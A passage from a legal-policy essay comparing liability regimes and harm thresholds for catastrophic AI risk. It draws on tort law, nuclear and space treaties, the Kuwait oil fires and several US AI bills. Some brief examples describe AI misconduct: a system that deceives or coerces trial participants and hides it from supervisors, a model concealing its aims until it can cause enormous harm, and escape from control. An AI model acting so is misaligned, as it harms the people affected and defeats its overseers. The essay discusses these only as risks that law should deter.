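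Yet the Hand formula requires the comprehensive measures, because they cost $150 million more than the advanced ones and prevent $800 million more in expected harm. If courts applied the formula strictly, the developer would do best to buy the basic measures and risk a negligence judgment.

Compulsory insurance is a more direct solution. If the developer also had to buy $45 billion of cover, at a premium equal to the expected payout, $50 billion would be at stake and the comprehensive measures would be its cheapest choice. Weil proposes insurance requirements that rise with a model's dangerous capabilities. A company that could neither afford a policy nor raise enough money to insure itself could not deploy the model. Compulsory insurance works only if insurers are willing to sell such cover and can tell a safe developer from a dangerous one.

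### Damages for near misses

No insurer could cover a disaster that killed most of humanity, and there might be no courts left to hear a claim. Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI lies in disasters too large to compensate, and would therefore make developers pay for that risk when a smaller accident reveals it.

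Suppose an AI system has to run a trial of a risky drug and cannot recruit enough people honestly. It deceives or coerces them into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred people each suffer $100,000 of harm, so ordinary compensation comes to $10 million. The jury also finds that using the system carried a 0.2% risk of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk was

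0.002 × $1 trillion = $2 billion

and the developer would pay this amount as punitive damages, $20 million to each victim.

Weil acknowledges two obstacles in American law. Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, and courts distrust awards many times larger than the compensation. State courts or legislatures could remove the first obstacle, but the second is harder to change because it comes from the US Constitution. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be valid, and the award in Weil's example is 200 times. The proposal still has some chance, because the court had upheld an even higher ratio in *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), partly because of the harm the defendant's scheme could have caused. A legislature might also avoid some of the difficulty by creating a separate charge for the risk,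 payable to the state, since the payment does not depend on blame.

The risk is also very hard to estimate. If the jury in the example had estimated it at 0.02%, the punitive damages would have fallen to $200 million. Weil replies that every policy to reduce AI risk relies on such an estimate, at least implicitly, and that a jury has the advantage of knowing how the system failed. That is true, but a regulator can revise a poor estimate, whereas a jury's estimate could ruin a company.

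Weil concedes that the scheme would work badly if near misses were rare. If only one in ten such releases led to a successful lawsuit, a developer deciding whether to release would expect to pay $200 million, not $2 billion. Restoring the full incentive would take a $20 billion award, which the company might be unable to pay. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI agents in 2026 suggests that warnings do occur. But if a model hid its aims until it could do enormous damage, there would be no earlier accident on which to base a claim.

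### Nuclear power

Congress faced a similar problem with nuclear reactors. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires operators to carry insurance and limits what they can owe after an accident. Each reactor now has its own policy, and if that is not enough, the operators of all large commercial reactors contribute. The two layers together provide about $16 billion. After a sufficiently serious release of radiation, operators must also give up most of their defences, so victims do not have to prove fault.

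Trout's *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) recommends a similar system for events in which AI causes, or easily could have caused, catastrophic losses. Frontier developers would be strictly liable up to a cap, and nobody else would be liable to the victims. The cap would keep premiums affordable, and exclusive liability would reduce litigation and the total insurers might have to pay. The ARCH Act, by contrast, has no cap and can make several developers liable for the same harm.

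Trout also expects insurance to counter a bias in the industry, where the most successful companies may be those that most underestimate the danger. A premium makes them pay according to the insurer's estimate instead. Insurers would have reasons to inspect developers, fund safety research and press for stricter regulation, as they do in the nuclear industry. The nuclear industry also polices itself through its Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which once led to a utility's chief executive being dismissed by passing its unheeded warnings to the company's board and the federal regulator.

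Weil rejects Price-Anderson as a model for AI because its liability cap leaves the public to bear the cost of the largest disasters. Governments know how to make reactors safe through regulation, but nobody knows how to do the same for highly capable AI. Trout answers that bankruptcy limits liability anyway. If the law sets the cap well above a company's assets and requires insurance, victims can recover more than they would without the cap.

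This works for a company with $5 billion, but not for Google, whose parent company is worth trillions. Trout suggests that raising the cap much above about $200 billion would not make developers more careful. A cap at that level would reduce what Google could owe.

### Objects falling from space

The Space Liability Convention of 1972 is a better precedent in one respect, because states accepted it for their own conduct, as they did the Protocol five years later. A state that launches an object into space is "absolutely liable" for damage it causes on the ground or to aircraft in flight. Claimants do not have to show that anyone could have expected the crash. If several states launch the object together, each is liable for the whole loss, and the treaty does not cap liability.

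In January 1978 the Soviet satellite Cosmos 954, which carried a nuclear reactor, broke up over northern Canada and scattered radioactive debris. Canada claimed about C$6 million for the search and clean-up. The Soviet Union paid C$3 million in 1981 without admitting liability.

The convention has a different rule for collisions in space, where a state pays for damage to another state's satellite only if it was at fault. States with satellites expose one another to similar risks, while a farmer on the ground endangers no satellite and can do little to avoid a falling one. Under the same distinction, an AI developer would be strictly liable to the public but liable to another frontier developer only if it was at fault.

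States gave up little by accepting absolute liability in 1972. Few of them launched anything, falling space objects rarely hurt anyone, and the damage was usually easy to trace. States accepted only an expectation standard with a very high damage threshold in the Protocol's environmental rules, which applied to ordinary military operations. Frontier AI developers are also few, but they could face much larger claims than the launching states did, so they have far more reason to resist unlimited liability.

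## How probable harm must be before it is expected

Supporters of all four positions would hold a developer liable for a catastrophe that it knew was practically certain. Their first disagreement is about whether it should also be liable for one that had a one-in-fifty chance of happening. The Protocol does not settle this, because its drafters attached no probability to the words "may be expected".

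### Three readings of the words

The most demanding reading requires the damage to be probable. The ICRC's commentary on Rule 45, its statement of the ban as customary law, refers to damage that a method of warfare will or probably will cause. If "probably" means more likely than not, the threshold is just over 50%. This matches ordinary speech, since people who expect rain usually think it more likely than not. But the ICRC used the phrase in arguing that armies have a duty to find out what damage their methods would cause, and may not have meant to set a minimum probability.

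A lower reading covers damage that is reasonably foreseeable, meaning likely enough that a sensible person would take it into account. The ICRC's *Guidelines on the Protection of the Natural Environment in Armed Conflict* use this phrase to determine how much of the affected area counts, so there it concerns the extent of the damage more than its likelihood. Wiheba accepts either likelihood or reasonable foreseeability, although the two tests give different answers when harm is foreseeable but improbable, like the crash a driver wears a seat belt to guard against.

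The lowest reading, on which a mere possibility of harm is enough, has some support in the word "may" but fits poorly with Article 56 of the Protocol. With some exceptions, that article forbids attacks on dams, dykes and nuclear power stations that "may cause" the release of dangerous forces and severe civilian losses. The drafters therefore had a shorter phrase for a possibility, but used "may be expected to cause" for the environment. Article 56 also suggests that they would act on a lower probability for a few targets where one mistake could flood a valley.

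Biggerstaff and Schmitt give no figure for how probable the damage must be. They come closest in a passing reference to operations "likely to cause" such damage, when they discuss whether states have ever held back from such an operation. The drafters of ENMOD listed events, such as earthquakes and tsunamis, that would have effects above the treaty's threshold or "could reasonably be expected" to. The US military's manual on the law of war likewise describes these effects as "likely".

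In 1985 the Joint Chiefs of Staff seem to have read the Protocol more loosely. They wrote that attacks on tankers and chemical carriers "might be expected to have" the prohibited effects. Few such attacks, however, would ruin a sea for decades. They also gave the uncertain meaning of Article 35(3) as a reason for their proposed reservation.

The ban is best read as requiring that harm be probable. This reading fits ordinary usage and the negotiating record, from which Biggerstaff and Schmitt quote a "widely shared assumption" that the article would not normally forbid incidental damage from conventional warfare. Because the ban ignores military advantage, a low threshold would also forbid a great many attacks on refineries and chemical plants, which states are unlikely to have intended. The reading is awkward for AI because a developer could release a model with a 40% chance of causing a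 catastrophe without breaking the ban.

### A low probability of disaster

The International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (2001) contain a formula that avoids this result. The Commission is a United Nations body of lawyers who codify and develop international law. Its articles cover lawful peacetime activities, such as running a chemical plant near a border, that could injure people or damage property or the environment in another country. They are not a treaty. *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (Pemmaraju, 2023), an account by the lawyer who led the later stages of the work, reports that the UN General Assembly "took note" of them.

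Article 2 defines the risk that brings an activity within the rules to include both a high probability of significant harm and "a low probability of causing disastrous transboundary harm". In its commentary, the International Law Commission explains that the threshold depends on the combined effect of an accident's probability and its magnitude. The probability needed therefore falls as the possible harm grows. The rules exclude a very low probability of merely significant harm, because otherwise they would cover almost every activity.

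The Commission describes "ultrahazardous" activities as involving a danger that is "rarely expected to materialize" but could be grave if it did. In that sense of "expected", a rule limited to expected harm would leave out the activities that, according to the same commentary, demand the most care.

The formula is still objective, since it depends on what a properly informed observer would have recognised. The duty also continues over time. In the commentary's example, an earthquake makes a safe reservoir dangerous, so continuing to operate it becomes a risky activity.

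The Commission could include low probabilities in its definition of risk because its articles do not ban anything. A government must assess the risk before it authorises the activity and take "all appropriate measures" to prevent the harm, or at least minimise the risk. The care it owes rises with the hazard. Neighbouring states are entitled to take part in managing the risk, but they cannot veto the project. If the same definition triggered an absolute ban, it would probably forbid nuclear power stations and large dams near a border, however well their operators ran them.

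The formula therefore belongs with the duty of care in Article 55(1) of the Protocol, and the flat ban should still require a higher probability of harm. A legislature could write both rules into an AI law. Developers would owe care even when a release carried a low probability of disaster, but would have to withhold a model only if disaster was probable.

Such a law would have to drop one of the Commission's limits. The 2001 articles apply only to harm that arises from the physical nature of an activity, so a literal copy for AI would leave out most misuse. The articles cover a stockpile of weapons, for example, because it might explode, but not because somebody might use the weapons.

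### One release at two probabilities

An invented example shows how much the choice matters. A developer is about to release a model that has a 2% chance of killing 1,000 people. A $50 million precaution would halve that chance. Each life is valued at $10 million.

Without the precaution, the expected number of deaths is

0.02 × 1,000 = 20

and with it, the number falls to 10. The precaution therefore saves 10 expected lives, worth $100 million, for $50 million. Under the Hand formula, leaving it out is negligent. If "expected" means probable, however, nobody expected any deaths, because there was a 98% chance that nobody would die.

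Now suppose the chance is 0.01%. The expected number of deaths is 0.1, and the precaution saves 0.05 of a life on average, worth $0.5 million. The precaution costs a hundred times that, so a careful developer may leave it out.

The table assumes that the developer knew these figures, released the model without the precaution, and caused the 1,000 deaths. It also assumes that 1,000 deaths would meet any damage threshold.

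| Position | 2% chance | 0.01% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Expectation standard, harm must be probable | Not liable | Not liable |
| Expectation standard, harm must be reasonably foreseeable | Probably liable | Doubtful |
| Expectation standard, harm need only be possible | Liable | Liable |
| Guilty mind, intent or knowledge required | Not liable | Not liable |
| Guilty mind, recklessness enough | Liable if the risk was substantial and unjustifiable, which is likely here | Probably not liable |
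| Ordinary negligence | Liable | Not liable for omitting this precaution |
| Strict liability | Liable | Liable |

When the probability of harm is 2%, the expectation standard in its most natural reading is more lenient than a recklessness rule. Recklessness has no fixed minimum probability, so a small risk can be enough if it is grave and the defendant had no good reason to take it. More defendants are usually liable under an objective test than under a test of what they knew, but this holds only if the two tests require a similar probability of harm. A legislature that adopted "may be expected" in the belief that it was always stricter than recklessness could therefore end up with a more lenient rule.

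Negligence is much like the Commission's formula, because the probability at which it requires a precaution falls as the harm grows. In the example, the $50 million precaution becomes worthwhile once the chance of a disaster that would kill 1,000 people reaches 1%. If the disaster would kill a million people, the precaution is worthwhile at one chance in 100,000. A fixed requirement that harm be probable would apply the same threshold to both disasters.

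Under a test that requires probable harm, the lawfulness of a release does not depend on how many other companies take the same risk. If developers make fifty releases, each with an independent 2% chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is about 64%. Mass deaths are then probable, but every release is lawful because no single release would probably cause them.

The lowest reading fails because it prohibits too much. Buying the precaution would reduce the chance of disaster from 2% to 1%, but a 1% chance is still a possibility, and the Protocol's ban has no exception for reasonable care. The company would have to withhold this model and practically every other capable one.

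The negligence row assumes, generously, that the victims can prove the missing precaution would have prevented the disaster. The precaution would have prevented only half of such disasters, so the chance that it would have prevented this one is exactly 50%, and American courts normally require more than 50%. Evidence of how the disaster unfolded would usually raise or lower that figure, but a plainly careless developer could still win.

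### The smoke over Kuwait

The probabilities in the example are given, but a real developer or army has to estimate them. By January 1991, Iraqi troops had mined most of Kuwait's oil wells with explosives, and that month scientists tried to predict how the climate would change if the troops set the wells on fire.

The most alarming forecasts came from researchers known for the theory of nuclear winter, which holds that smoke from a nuclear war would block sunlight and cool the Earth. Paul Crutzen, director of the Max Planck Institute for Chemistry, warned of "a nuclear-winter-like situation" in TIME's *The Deadly Plumes of War*. In *A Weapon Beyond Control* (Los Angeles Times, 1991), Carl Sagan and Richard Turco explained that soot absorbs sunlight and heats the surrounding air, which rises and carries the soot with it. The higher the smoke goes, the farther it travels before it falls or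 rain washes it out. They calculated that the smoke might cover all of South Asia, and perhaps 20% to 40% of the Northern Hemisphere. A single night of frost beneath it could destroy the Asian rice crop.

They were also worried about the monsoon, as Zimmer (1992) explained in *Discover*. Each summer the Tibetan plateau heats up, the air above it rises, and moist air from the ocean moves in and brings rain. If smoke cooled the plateau by even a couple of degrees, the rains that hundreds of millions of people depend on might fail.

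Other specialists disagreed before the main fires began. *Nuclear winter from gulf war discounted*, in *Science*, reported that the British Meteorological Office and the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory expected little effect on global temperatures. Michael MacCracken, who led the Livermore group, compared the worst plausible cloud of pollution to a bad day at Los Angeles airport. A consulting firm's January report for the Pentagon dismissed climate change as unlikely, according to *Kuwait Oil Well Fires Threaten Health, Crops* in the Los Angeles Times. The Los Angeles Times (1991) also reported that a former Kuwait Oil Company engineer disputed a prediction that putting out the burning wells would take years.

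In late February, the retreating army lit more than 600 fires. Two teams of climate modellers published results while the fires were still burning. Browning, Allam and Ballard (1991), in *Environmental effects from burning oil wells in Kuwait*, constrained their model with satellite observations and calculated that daytime temperatures would drop by about 10 °C within some 200 km of the fires, but that any change in the monsoon was unlikely to exceed natural year-to-year variation. Bakan (1991), in *Climate response to smoke from the burning oil wells in Kuwait*, found a cooling of 4 °C in the Gulf region, no significant change elsewhere and no weakening of the Indian monsoon.

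*Airborne Studies of the Smoke from the Kuwait Oil Fires* (Hobbs and Radke, 1992) reports measurements taken by two research aircraft between 16 May and 12 June 1991. The regional effects were severe. The smoke absorbed 75% to 80% of the sun's radiation in parts of the Gulf, and Bahrain, about 400 km from Kuwait, had its coldest May in 35 years, about 4 °C below normal. The global effects were probably insignificant because the aircraft never found smoke above about 6 km, and the stratosphere, where smoke can linger for months, began at about 13 km.

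The theory of rising soot was sound, but several of its numbers were wrong. Sunlight heated the smoke and lifted some of it, though not very far. The smoke was paler than expected, partly because salt from the oil fields scattered light. Its particles also attracted water, so clouds and rain removed them within days. Nuclear winter calculations had used a figure of 3% to 10% for the share of burning petroleum that would turn into soot. Hobbs and Radke measured 0.3% to 0.6% in the combined plumes, although pools of burning oil produced more.

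The more reassuring forecasts had errors too. Soot totalled about a twentieth of some worst-case predictions. The prediction that Hobbs and Radke cite is from Bakan, who had nevertheless forecast the monsoon correctly. Richard Small, an atmospheric scientist at a Californian think tank, expected most of the smoke to rise only two miles. Most of it did, but Zimmer reports that some reached four. Firefighters extinguished the last well on 6 November 1991, although some early estimates were that the work would take three years.

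### What anyone could have expected

The Protocol did not apply to the Gulf War, but suppose a court had to decide what damage the Iraqi army could have expected when it lit the oil wells. Even the researchers who ruled out a global disaster expected darkness and cooling around the Gulf. The court could find that this regional damage was probable without settling the experts' dispute about the monsoon. It would still have to decide whether the expected damage was large enough to meet the Protocol's standard.

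A failed monsoon is a harder case. If damage must be probable, the court would have to reject it, because several serious research groups had found such a failure unlikely. Under the Commission's formula, it would qualify as a low probability of disaster. Even if the court gave the pessimists only one chance in a hundred of being right, and 200 million people stood to lose their harvest, the expected loss would be the harvests of two million people. The US Defense Department later concluded that burning the wells had no military purpose, as Biggerstaff and Schmitt recount. The army would therefore have given up almost nothing by leaving them alone, far less than a developer would give up by withholding a useful model.

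Sagan and Turco used both kinds of argument. They admitted they could not be certain, but thought the danger to Asian food supplies "likely enough" to affect war plans. They added that military planners traditionally consider even remote contingencies if the consequences are serious enough. The harm they feared did not occur, which weakens the first argument, but the second does not depend on the forecast being probable.

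The monsoon's survival does not prove that the warning was unreasonable either. If a forecaster correctly puts the chance of disaster at 10%, there will be no disaster nine times out of ten. The aircraft measurements are better evidence than the outcome, because they show which assumptions were wrong. It would be careless to make the same forecast today with the old soot figures, but in January 1991 those figures came largely from small experimental fires, and nobody had measured anything comparable.

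### When experts disagree

An expectation standard needs a rule for when experts disagree. If it required consensus, a developer could defeat any claim by finding one qualified dissenter. But if one qualified warning were enough, almost any ambitious project would be unlawful, and a company could stop a rival's release by getting a friendly scientist to issue a warning.

Averaging the estimates is better than either, because it lets a minority view affect how much care the developer owes without giving the minority a veto. Suppose half the experts in the invented example put the chance of disaster at 2% and the other half at 0.01%. The average is just over 1%, which makes the precaution worth slightly more than its $50 million cost, so the developer should take it. If only one expert in ten holds the higher figure, the average is about 0.2% and the precaution is worth about $10 million. The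 developer may then leave it out, but should take any equally effective precaution that costs less than $10 million.

A simple average gives every expert's estimate equal weight, but experts are seldom equally reliable. Those who use the same data can repeat the same mistake, and some have a financial interest in the answer. A court should therefore examine the reasons behind each estimate. It could ask whether each step in the feared chain of events is plausible, which figures are based on measurements, and whether the developer could have checked the rest at reasonable cost. In the Kuwait case, these questions would have directed attention to the colour of the smoke and the height it would reach, which were the points on which the forecasts were wrong.

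The court should also look at the original analysis rather than its author's public statements. On television, Sagan said that massive crop failures seemed to be "in the cards", especially for South Asia. Turco later complained to Zimmer that in such interviews the contingencies get dropped and a scientist is saddled with one prediction. AI researchers and executives give similar interviews, and a court could easily mistake a striking sentence for a considered estimate.

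### When nobody can give a number

Sometimes any estimate of the probability of harm would be little more than a guess. A new model may be able to do something that no earlier model could, so there is no record of accidents to count, and tests can reveal only part of what it will do. In such cases, a standard that requires probable harm lets the developer win easily, because the claimant has to prove a probability that nobody knows.

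The International Law Commission's commentary says that prevention could involve measures taken "by way of abundant caution", even without full scientific certainty, to avoid serious or irreversible damage. A state must also take continuing steps to identify which activities are dangerous, so its duty consists more of investigation when less is known about an activity.

For a developer, taking care would mean running the tests that a well-informed specialist would want, releasing the model to a small group first, and keeping the ability to withdraw it. A court doesn't need to know the probability of disaster to judge whether the developer took these steps. The amount of care required would still depend on the size of the feared harm and the cost of avoiding it.

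Critics can object that abundant caution has no natural limit, since people can imagine a catastrophe from almost any invention. This is a strong objection to a ban, because if an unquantified danger were enough to forbid a release, the developer would have to prove that its model was safe, which may be impossible. It is a weaker objection to a duty to investigate and take affordable precautions, because the developer can satisfy that duty and then release the model. The Commission also makes the duty of caution subject to the state's capacity, and requires that the state knew or should have known of a risk of significant harm.

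That last condition excludes harm of a kind that nobody could have foreseen. According to the commentary, the state where the activity takes place generally does not bear the risk of unforeseeable consequences. The neighbouring country therefore bears it, as an AI developer's victims would without strict liability.

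## How large the harm must be

A commander who expects an attack to damage the environment breaks the Protocol's ban only if the expected damage is "widespread, long-term and severe". The treaty defines none of these terms. American AI bills mostly avoid this vagueness by using numbers, such as 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage, but they set the threshold at a far lower level of harm.

### Three undefined words

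The negotiators of the Protocol could have borrowed definitions from ENMOD, whose drafters had agreed in 1976 on meanings for three words very similar to the Protocol's, though only for the purposes of that treaty. According to the *Guidelines on the Protection of the Natural Environment in Armed Conflict*, Argentina, Egypt, Italy, Mexico and other states insisted that the Protocol's words did not mean the same thing. They said little about how the meanings differed.

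The negotiating record contains one explanation for the missing definitions. A working group called Biotope thought the damage might last "perhaps for ten years or more", but it named no period because it believed nobody could be certain how long. The vague wording probably also made agreement easier, because governments that took "long-term" to mean years and those that took it to mean decades could both accept it.

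Murphy and colleagues have since suggested meanings for the Protocol's words, which the table sets beside ENMOD's.

| | ENMOD (any one is enough) | Protocol, as the ICRC's lawyers read it (all three needed) |
|---|---|---|
| Area | Several hundred square kilometres | Several hundred square kilometres |
| Duration | Months, or about a season | Years, possibly 10 to 30 |
| Severity | Significant harm or disruption affecting people's lives, resources (natural or economic) or other assets | Large-scale disruption of an ecosystem, or large-scale harm to the population's health or survival |

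Murphy and colleagues borrow ENMOD's figure for area because it is the only legal definition of "widespread" and any other number would be arbitrary. A US Army handbook and New Zealand's military manual use much the same figure. It is low compared with the damage the delegates were discussing. Some spoke of the destruction of entire regions, and the spraying in South Vietnam covered about 25,000 square kilometres, some fifty times a threshold of 500 square kilometres. Murphy and colleagues add that an even smaller area might be enough if the damage wiped out a species, since the loss would have effects far beyond its habitat.

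The Protocol clearly requires longer-lasting harm than ENMOD does. According to the official record, which Wiheba quotes, some delegates wanted a minimum of 20 or 30 years, and others considered the destruction of French battlefields in the First World War to be outside the ban. The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) has proposed ENMOD's single season as a starting point for a clearer definition. Murphy and colleagues do not go that far, reasoning that ENMOD's negotiators had hurricanes and tidal waves in mind, while the Protocol's were thinking of disrupted ecosystems, which take longer to show damage and to recover. People in Vietnam still suffer from the defoliants, so the damage there could meet even a 30-year test.

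Severity has no natural unit of measurement. Negotiators dropped early proposals to ban any method that upset the balance of nature, because even a small disturbance can upset it. The record mentions shell craters and a flattened clump of trees as damage too slight to count. At the other extreme, North Vietnam and Mongolia gave examples involving the deaths of two to three million people. Murphy and colleagues concede that the required scale between these extremes remains vague. Severity also depends on the place, because a weapon that does passing harm to ordinary farmland may severely damage a desert or the last habitat of a rare animal.

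### Why "and" asks for more than "or"

If an army seeds clouds and floods 500 square kilometres for a few weeks, the flood meets ENMOD's threshold on area alone but not the Protocol's, because it is too brief. A chemical that poisons one small valley for a century also does not meet the Protocol's threshold, because the damage is not widespread, however long and severe it is.

The word "and" raises the bar for foresight as well. Imagine that a commander's advisers put the chance of widespread damage at 80%, of long-term damage at 70% and of severe damage at 80%. If these chances are independent, the chance of all three together is

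0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.448

or about 45%. Each kind of damage is probable, but the combination is not. If "expected" means more likely than not, the attack is lawful. With "or" in place of "and", the chance of meeting the threshold would be almost 99%. In reality the three are related, because a very large spill usually takes longer to clear, so the gap would be narrower than this.

Murphy and colleagues found that some military manuals, including those of South Africa, Switzerland and Ukraine, leave out one or two of the conditions or join them with "or" instead of "and". A country can use such a manual to hold its own soldiers to a stricter rule, but this does not change what the treaty requires of anyone else.

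### The record since 1977

No international court appears to have found that wartime damage met the Protocol's threshold. The strongest candidate is the burning of Kuwait's oil wells in the Gulf War of 1990–1991, but no court could have applied the treaty rule to it because Iraq had not joined the treaty.

The soot that fell on Kuwait covered roughly 8,000 square kilometres, many times the ICRC lawyers' figure for area. According to Britain's 2004 military manual, which Murphy and colleagues cite, the damage would probably have been widespread and severe enough. They do not cite the manual on duration, where the case is weaker. The smoke cleared within months of the last fire, and the US Defense Department told Congress in 1992 that it was not clear the damage would last the decades that "long-term" implied. But lakes of spilled oil soaked into the desert, and Kuwait was still cleaning up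 the soil some thirty years later. If any of the damage lasted long enough to meet the test, it was probably the damage from the oil on the ground rather than the smoke.

A committee advised the prosecutor of the Yugoslav tribunal on whether to investigate NATO for its 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia. It reported in 2000 that the environmental damage did not reach the threshold. The committee relied on the findings of UNEP's investigators, who had found serious pollution that threatened human health at several sites, but no catastrophe "affecting the Balkans region as a whole". If the committee meant that damage must affect a whole region to be widespread, its test was far stricter than one of several hundred square kilometres. Hulme disagreed with the result, arguing that the pollution of the Danube and of the air over Yugoslavia was widespread.

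The committee was not a court. It complained of a lack of corroborated sources, so its conclusion partly reflects how little it knew about the damage. It also thought the duration of damage should be measured in years, not months.

Ethiopia asked the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission to award compensation for gum and resin plants, trees, seedlings and farm terraces lost in the war of 1998–2000. The commission held that both the allegations and the evidence fell well below the threshold, so Ethiopia would have lost this argument even if it had proved everything it alleged.

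The destruction of the Kakhovka dam in Ukraine may be a better test. The dam, which Russian forces controlled, collapsed on 6 June 2023. Ukraine accuses Russia of blowing it up, and Russia denies it. Water flooded about 600 square kilometres downstream, and a reservoir of more than 2,000 square kilometres drained away. Both countries are parties to the Protocol. The area is large enough on the ICRC lawyers' reading, and the damage to people and wildlife was plainly serious, so the dispute would again be about duration. Young willows and poplars have spread over much of the dry reservoir bed, but its sediment contains heavy metals that could persist for a long time.

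Three years later, nobody had gone on trial for it. *Підозри у справі про підрив Каховської ГЕС можуть оголосити до кінця року* (2026), a June report by the Ukrainian news agency UNN, describes an expert examination by 20 specialists that was still under way. Prosecutors planned to have either an indictment or notices of suspicion, which formally name suspects in Ukraine, ready by the end of 2026.

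In a similar case that has gone further, Ukrainian prosecutors have charged two Russian generals with ecocide over a 2022 attack on the Oskil dam in the Kharkiv region, which drained its reservoir and flooded the land below. Kazak, Kopytsia and Puhach (2026) write in *Beyond Defining Ecocide* that the difficult question for investigators and courts is what exactly counts as harm. A river system may lose some species and gain others after a dam breaks, so a court needs a baseline to judge whether the change is damage.

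Neither case is certain to clarify the Protocol. Ukraine's ecocide offence covers the mass destruction of plants or animals, the poisoning of air or water, and other acts that may cause an ecological disaster. It does not use the Protocol's terms "widespread, long-term and severe", so judges could convict without deciding whether the damage met them.

### Figures for an AI catastrophe

An AI law can instead set its harm threshold in deaths and dollars, as California's SB 53, the Illinois liability shield SB 3444 and the ARCH Act do. A federal bill that Anthropic drafted and circulated in Congress, which Politico published in October 2026, does the same.

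According to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026), the draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026) quotes a company statement that the draft represents the proposals in Anthropic's policy framework.

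| | People | Property | Timing | Source of the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | A single incident | Help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; an unsupervised cyberattack or serious crime; escape from control |
| SB 3444 | 100 or more killed or seriously injured | At least $1 billion | No limit stated | A chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; criminal conduct by a model without meaningful human intervention |
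| ARCH Act | 100 or more killed, or 500 or more with substantial injury or illness | More than $1 billion | One event, or a total over twelve months | Any |
| Anthropic draft | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | The risk must be imminent | A biological weapon; escape from control; a cyberattack |

Only SB 53 is law. Its figure of about 50 people also appears outside California and the Anthropic draft. Fortune (2026) reported that SB 3261, a rival Illinois bill that Anthropic supported, would require companies to report incidents that could kill or seriously injure 50 or more people.

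Under each definition, meeting one figure is enough. A cyberattack that destroys $2 billion of equipment can qualify even if it hurts nobody, and a biological weapon that kills 200 people can qualify even if it damages no property. The ARCH Act also treats significant disruption of critical infrastructure as catastrophic, with no numerical threshold.

The AI bills are right to use "or" rather than the Protocol's "and". With "and", an engineered virus that killed 100,000 people in a month and then died out might not qualify, because the outbreak was not long-term. A duration requirement is sensible for damage to forests and rivers, which can recover, but not for deaths, which are permanent however quickly the outbreak ends.

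Similar thresholds can also apply to different ranges of harm. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, observes that the draft's thresholds mirror those in California's AI laws. The numbers are similar, but the draft lists fewer dangers. If someone used a model's expert help to build a chemical weapon and killed thousands, that would be a catastrophe under SB 53, but apparently not under the draft unless a cyberattack or a loss of control was also involved. Anthropic has told lawmakers that it will rewrite part of the bill, but the part it named concerns overriding state laws.

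The two liability bills count harm that has already happened, while SB 53 and the Anthropic draft count harm that a model might cause. For a risk, the figure measures only the size of the possible harm, so another word has to specify how likely or how near it must be. SB 53 uses "material" and the Anthropic draft uses "imminent".

### Whether the Protocol's threshold made it unusable

Critics of the Protocol's threshold have strong evidence. After almost fifty years, no international court seems to have applied the ban against anyone, and a commander who consults the ICRC's lawyers still cannot tell whether damage lasting eight years counts as long-term. UNEP has called for a clearer definition of "widespread" so that the protection works in practice. Hulme and other scholars consider the threshold too high.

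Defenders reply that a ban that applies regardless of military advantage needs a high threshold. They can add that the rule may work without leading to court judgments, if it makes armies avoid the worst methods when planning operations. This is hard to test, and Biggerstaff and Schmitt found little evidence of any state holding back because of the rule.

The main reply justifies a high threshold but not a vague one. States could have banned damage that affects at least 1,000 square kilometres for at least ten years. That ban would still have been narrow, and commanders could have applied it more easily before an attack, when they have to apply it. An army could exploit a precise figure by planning to ruin 990 square kilometres, but both the army and its critics would know where the limit was.

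Simple arithmetic gives a rough idea of how high a ceiling for AI should be. Suppose a law forbids any release that is more than 50% likely to kill at least *T* people. Every forbidden release then has an expected toll of more than *T*/2 deaths. A simple balancing test, which compares the lives a model is expected to save with the deaths it is expected to cause, would allow such a release only if the model was expected to save more than *T*/2 people.

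With California's figure, *T* is 51, and a ceiling could wrongly forbid a model that would save as few as 26 lives. If *T* were 100,000, the ceiling could wrongly forbid only a model that would save more than 50,000 people, and the mistake would matter only if the developer could not save them by releasing a safer version. A legislature could therefore set *T* by estimating the greatest benefit that would be lost if one company had to withhold one model. That estimate would be uncertain, but surely far above 51.

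Lower figures make sense where the consequences are milder. If SB 53 sets its figure too low, a developer has to assess and describe some tolerable risks, but it can still release the model. The Anthropic draft uses almost the same figure for a power to stop a release, which is less alarming because the law would also take benefits into account. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, explains that the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would have to consider the harm that a blocking order would do to the developer, its users and the public.

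Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, objects that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm to the public from leaving the model available. A judge who had just found an imminent risk of catastrophe would presumably consider that harm anyway, but an express instruction to consider only one side could affect a close case. Adding one sentence to the bill would fix this.

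### Harms that the figures miss

Thresholds designed for sudden disasters work badly for slow ones. The Protocol requires damage to be long-term, while the Anthropic draft requires a risk to be imminent. Suppose a model gives a terrorist group a reliable plan for making a pathogen that will take two years to carry out. The deaths may be foreseeable from the start, but they are arguably not imminent until the group has nearly finished, when blocking the model would no longer help.

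The ARCH Act deals with scattered harm better than the other bills because it adds up deaths and injuries from all of one developer's models over any twelve months. If 100 users killed themselves in separate incidents within a year after encouragement from one company's chatbots, the deaths could qualify as catastrophic harm. They could not qualify under SB 53, which requires the deaths to arise from a single incident. But a developer whose models caused 95 deaths a year would never reach the ARCH Act's threshold for deaths, even though the total after ten years would be 950. Ten developers that each caused 60 deaths in one year would not reach it either, although 600 people would have died.

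SB 3444 sets no period over which harm is counted. Reaching its harm threshold triggers a shield from liability, so the developer would have a reason to add up scattered injuries. A company sued by 100 people seriously injured by one model's criminal conduct in unrelated episodes could argue that the injuries together amounted to a critical harm, and that a merely careless developer owed the plaintiffs nothing.

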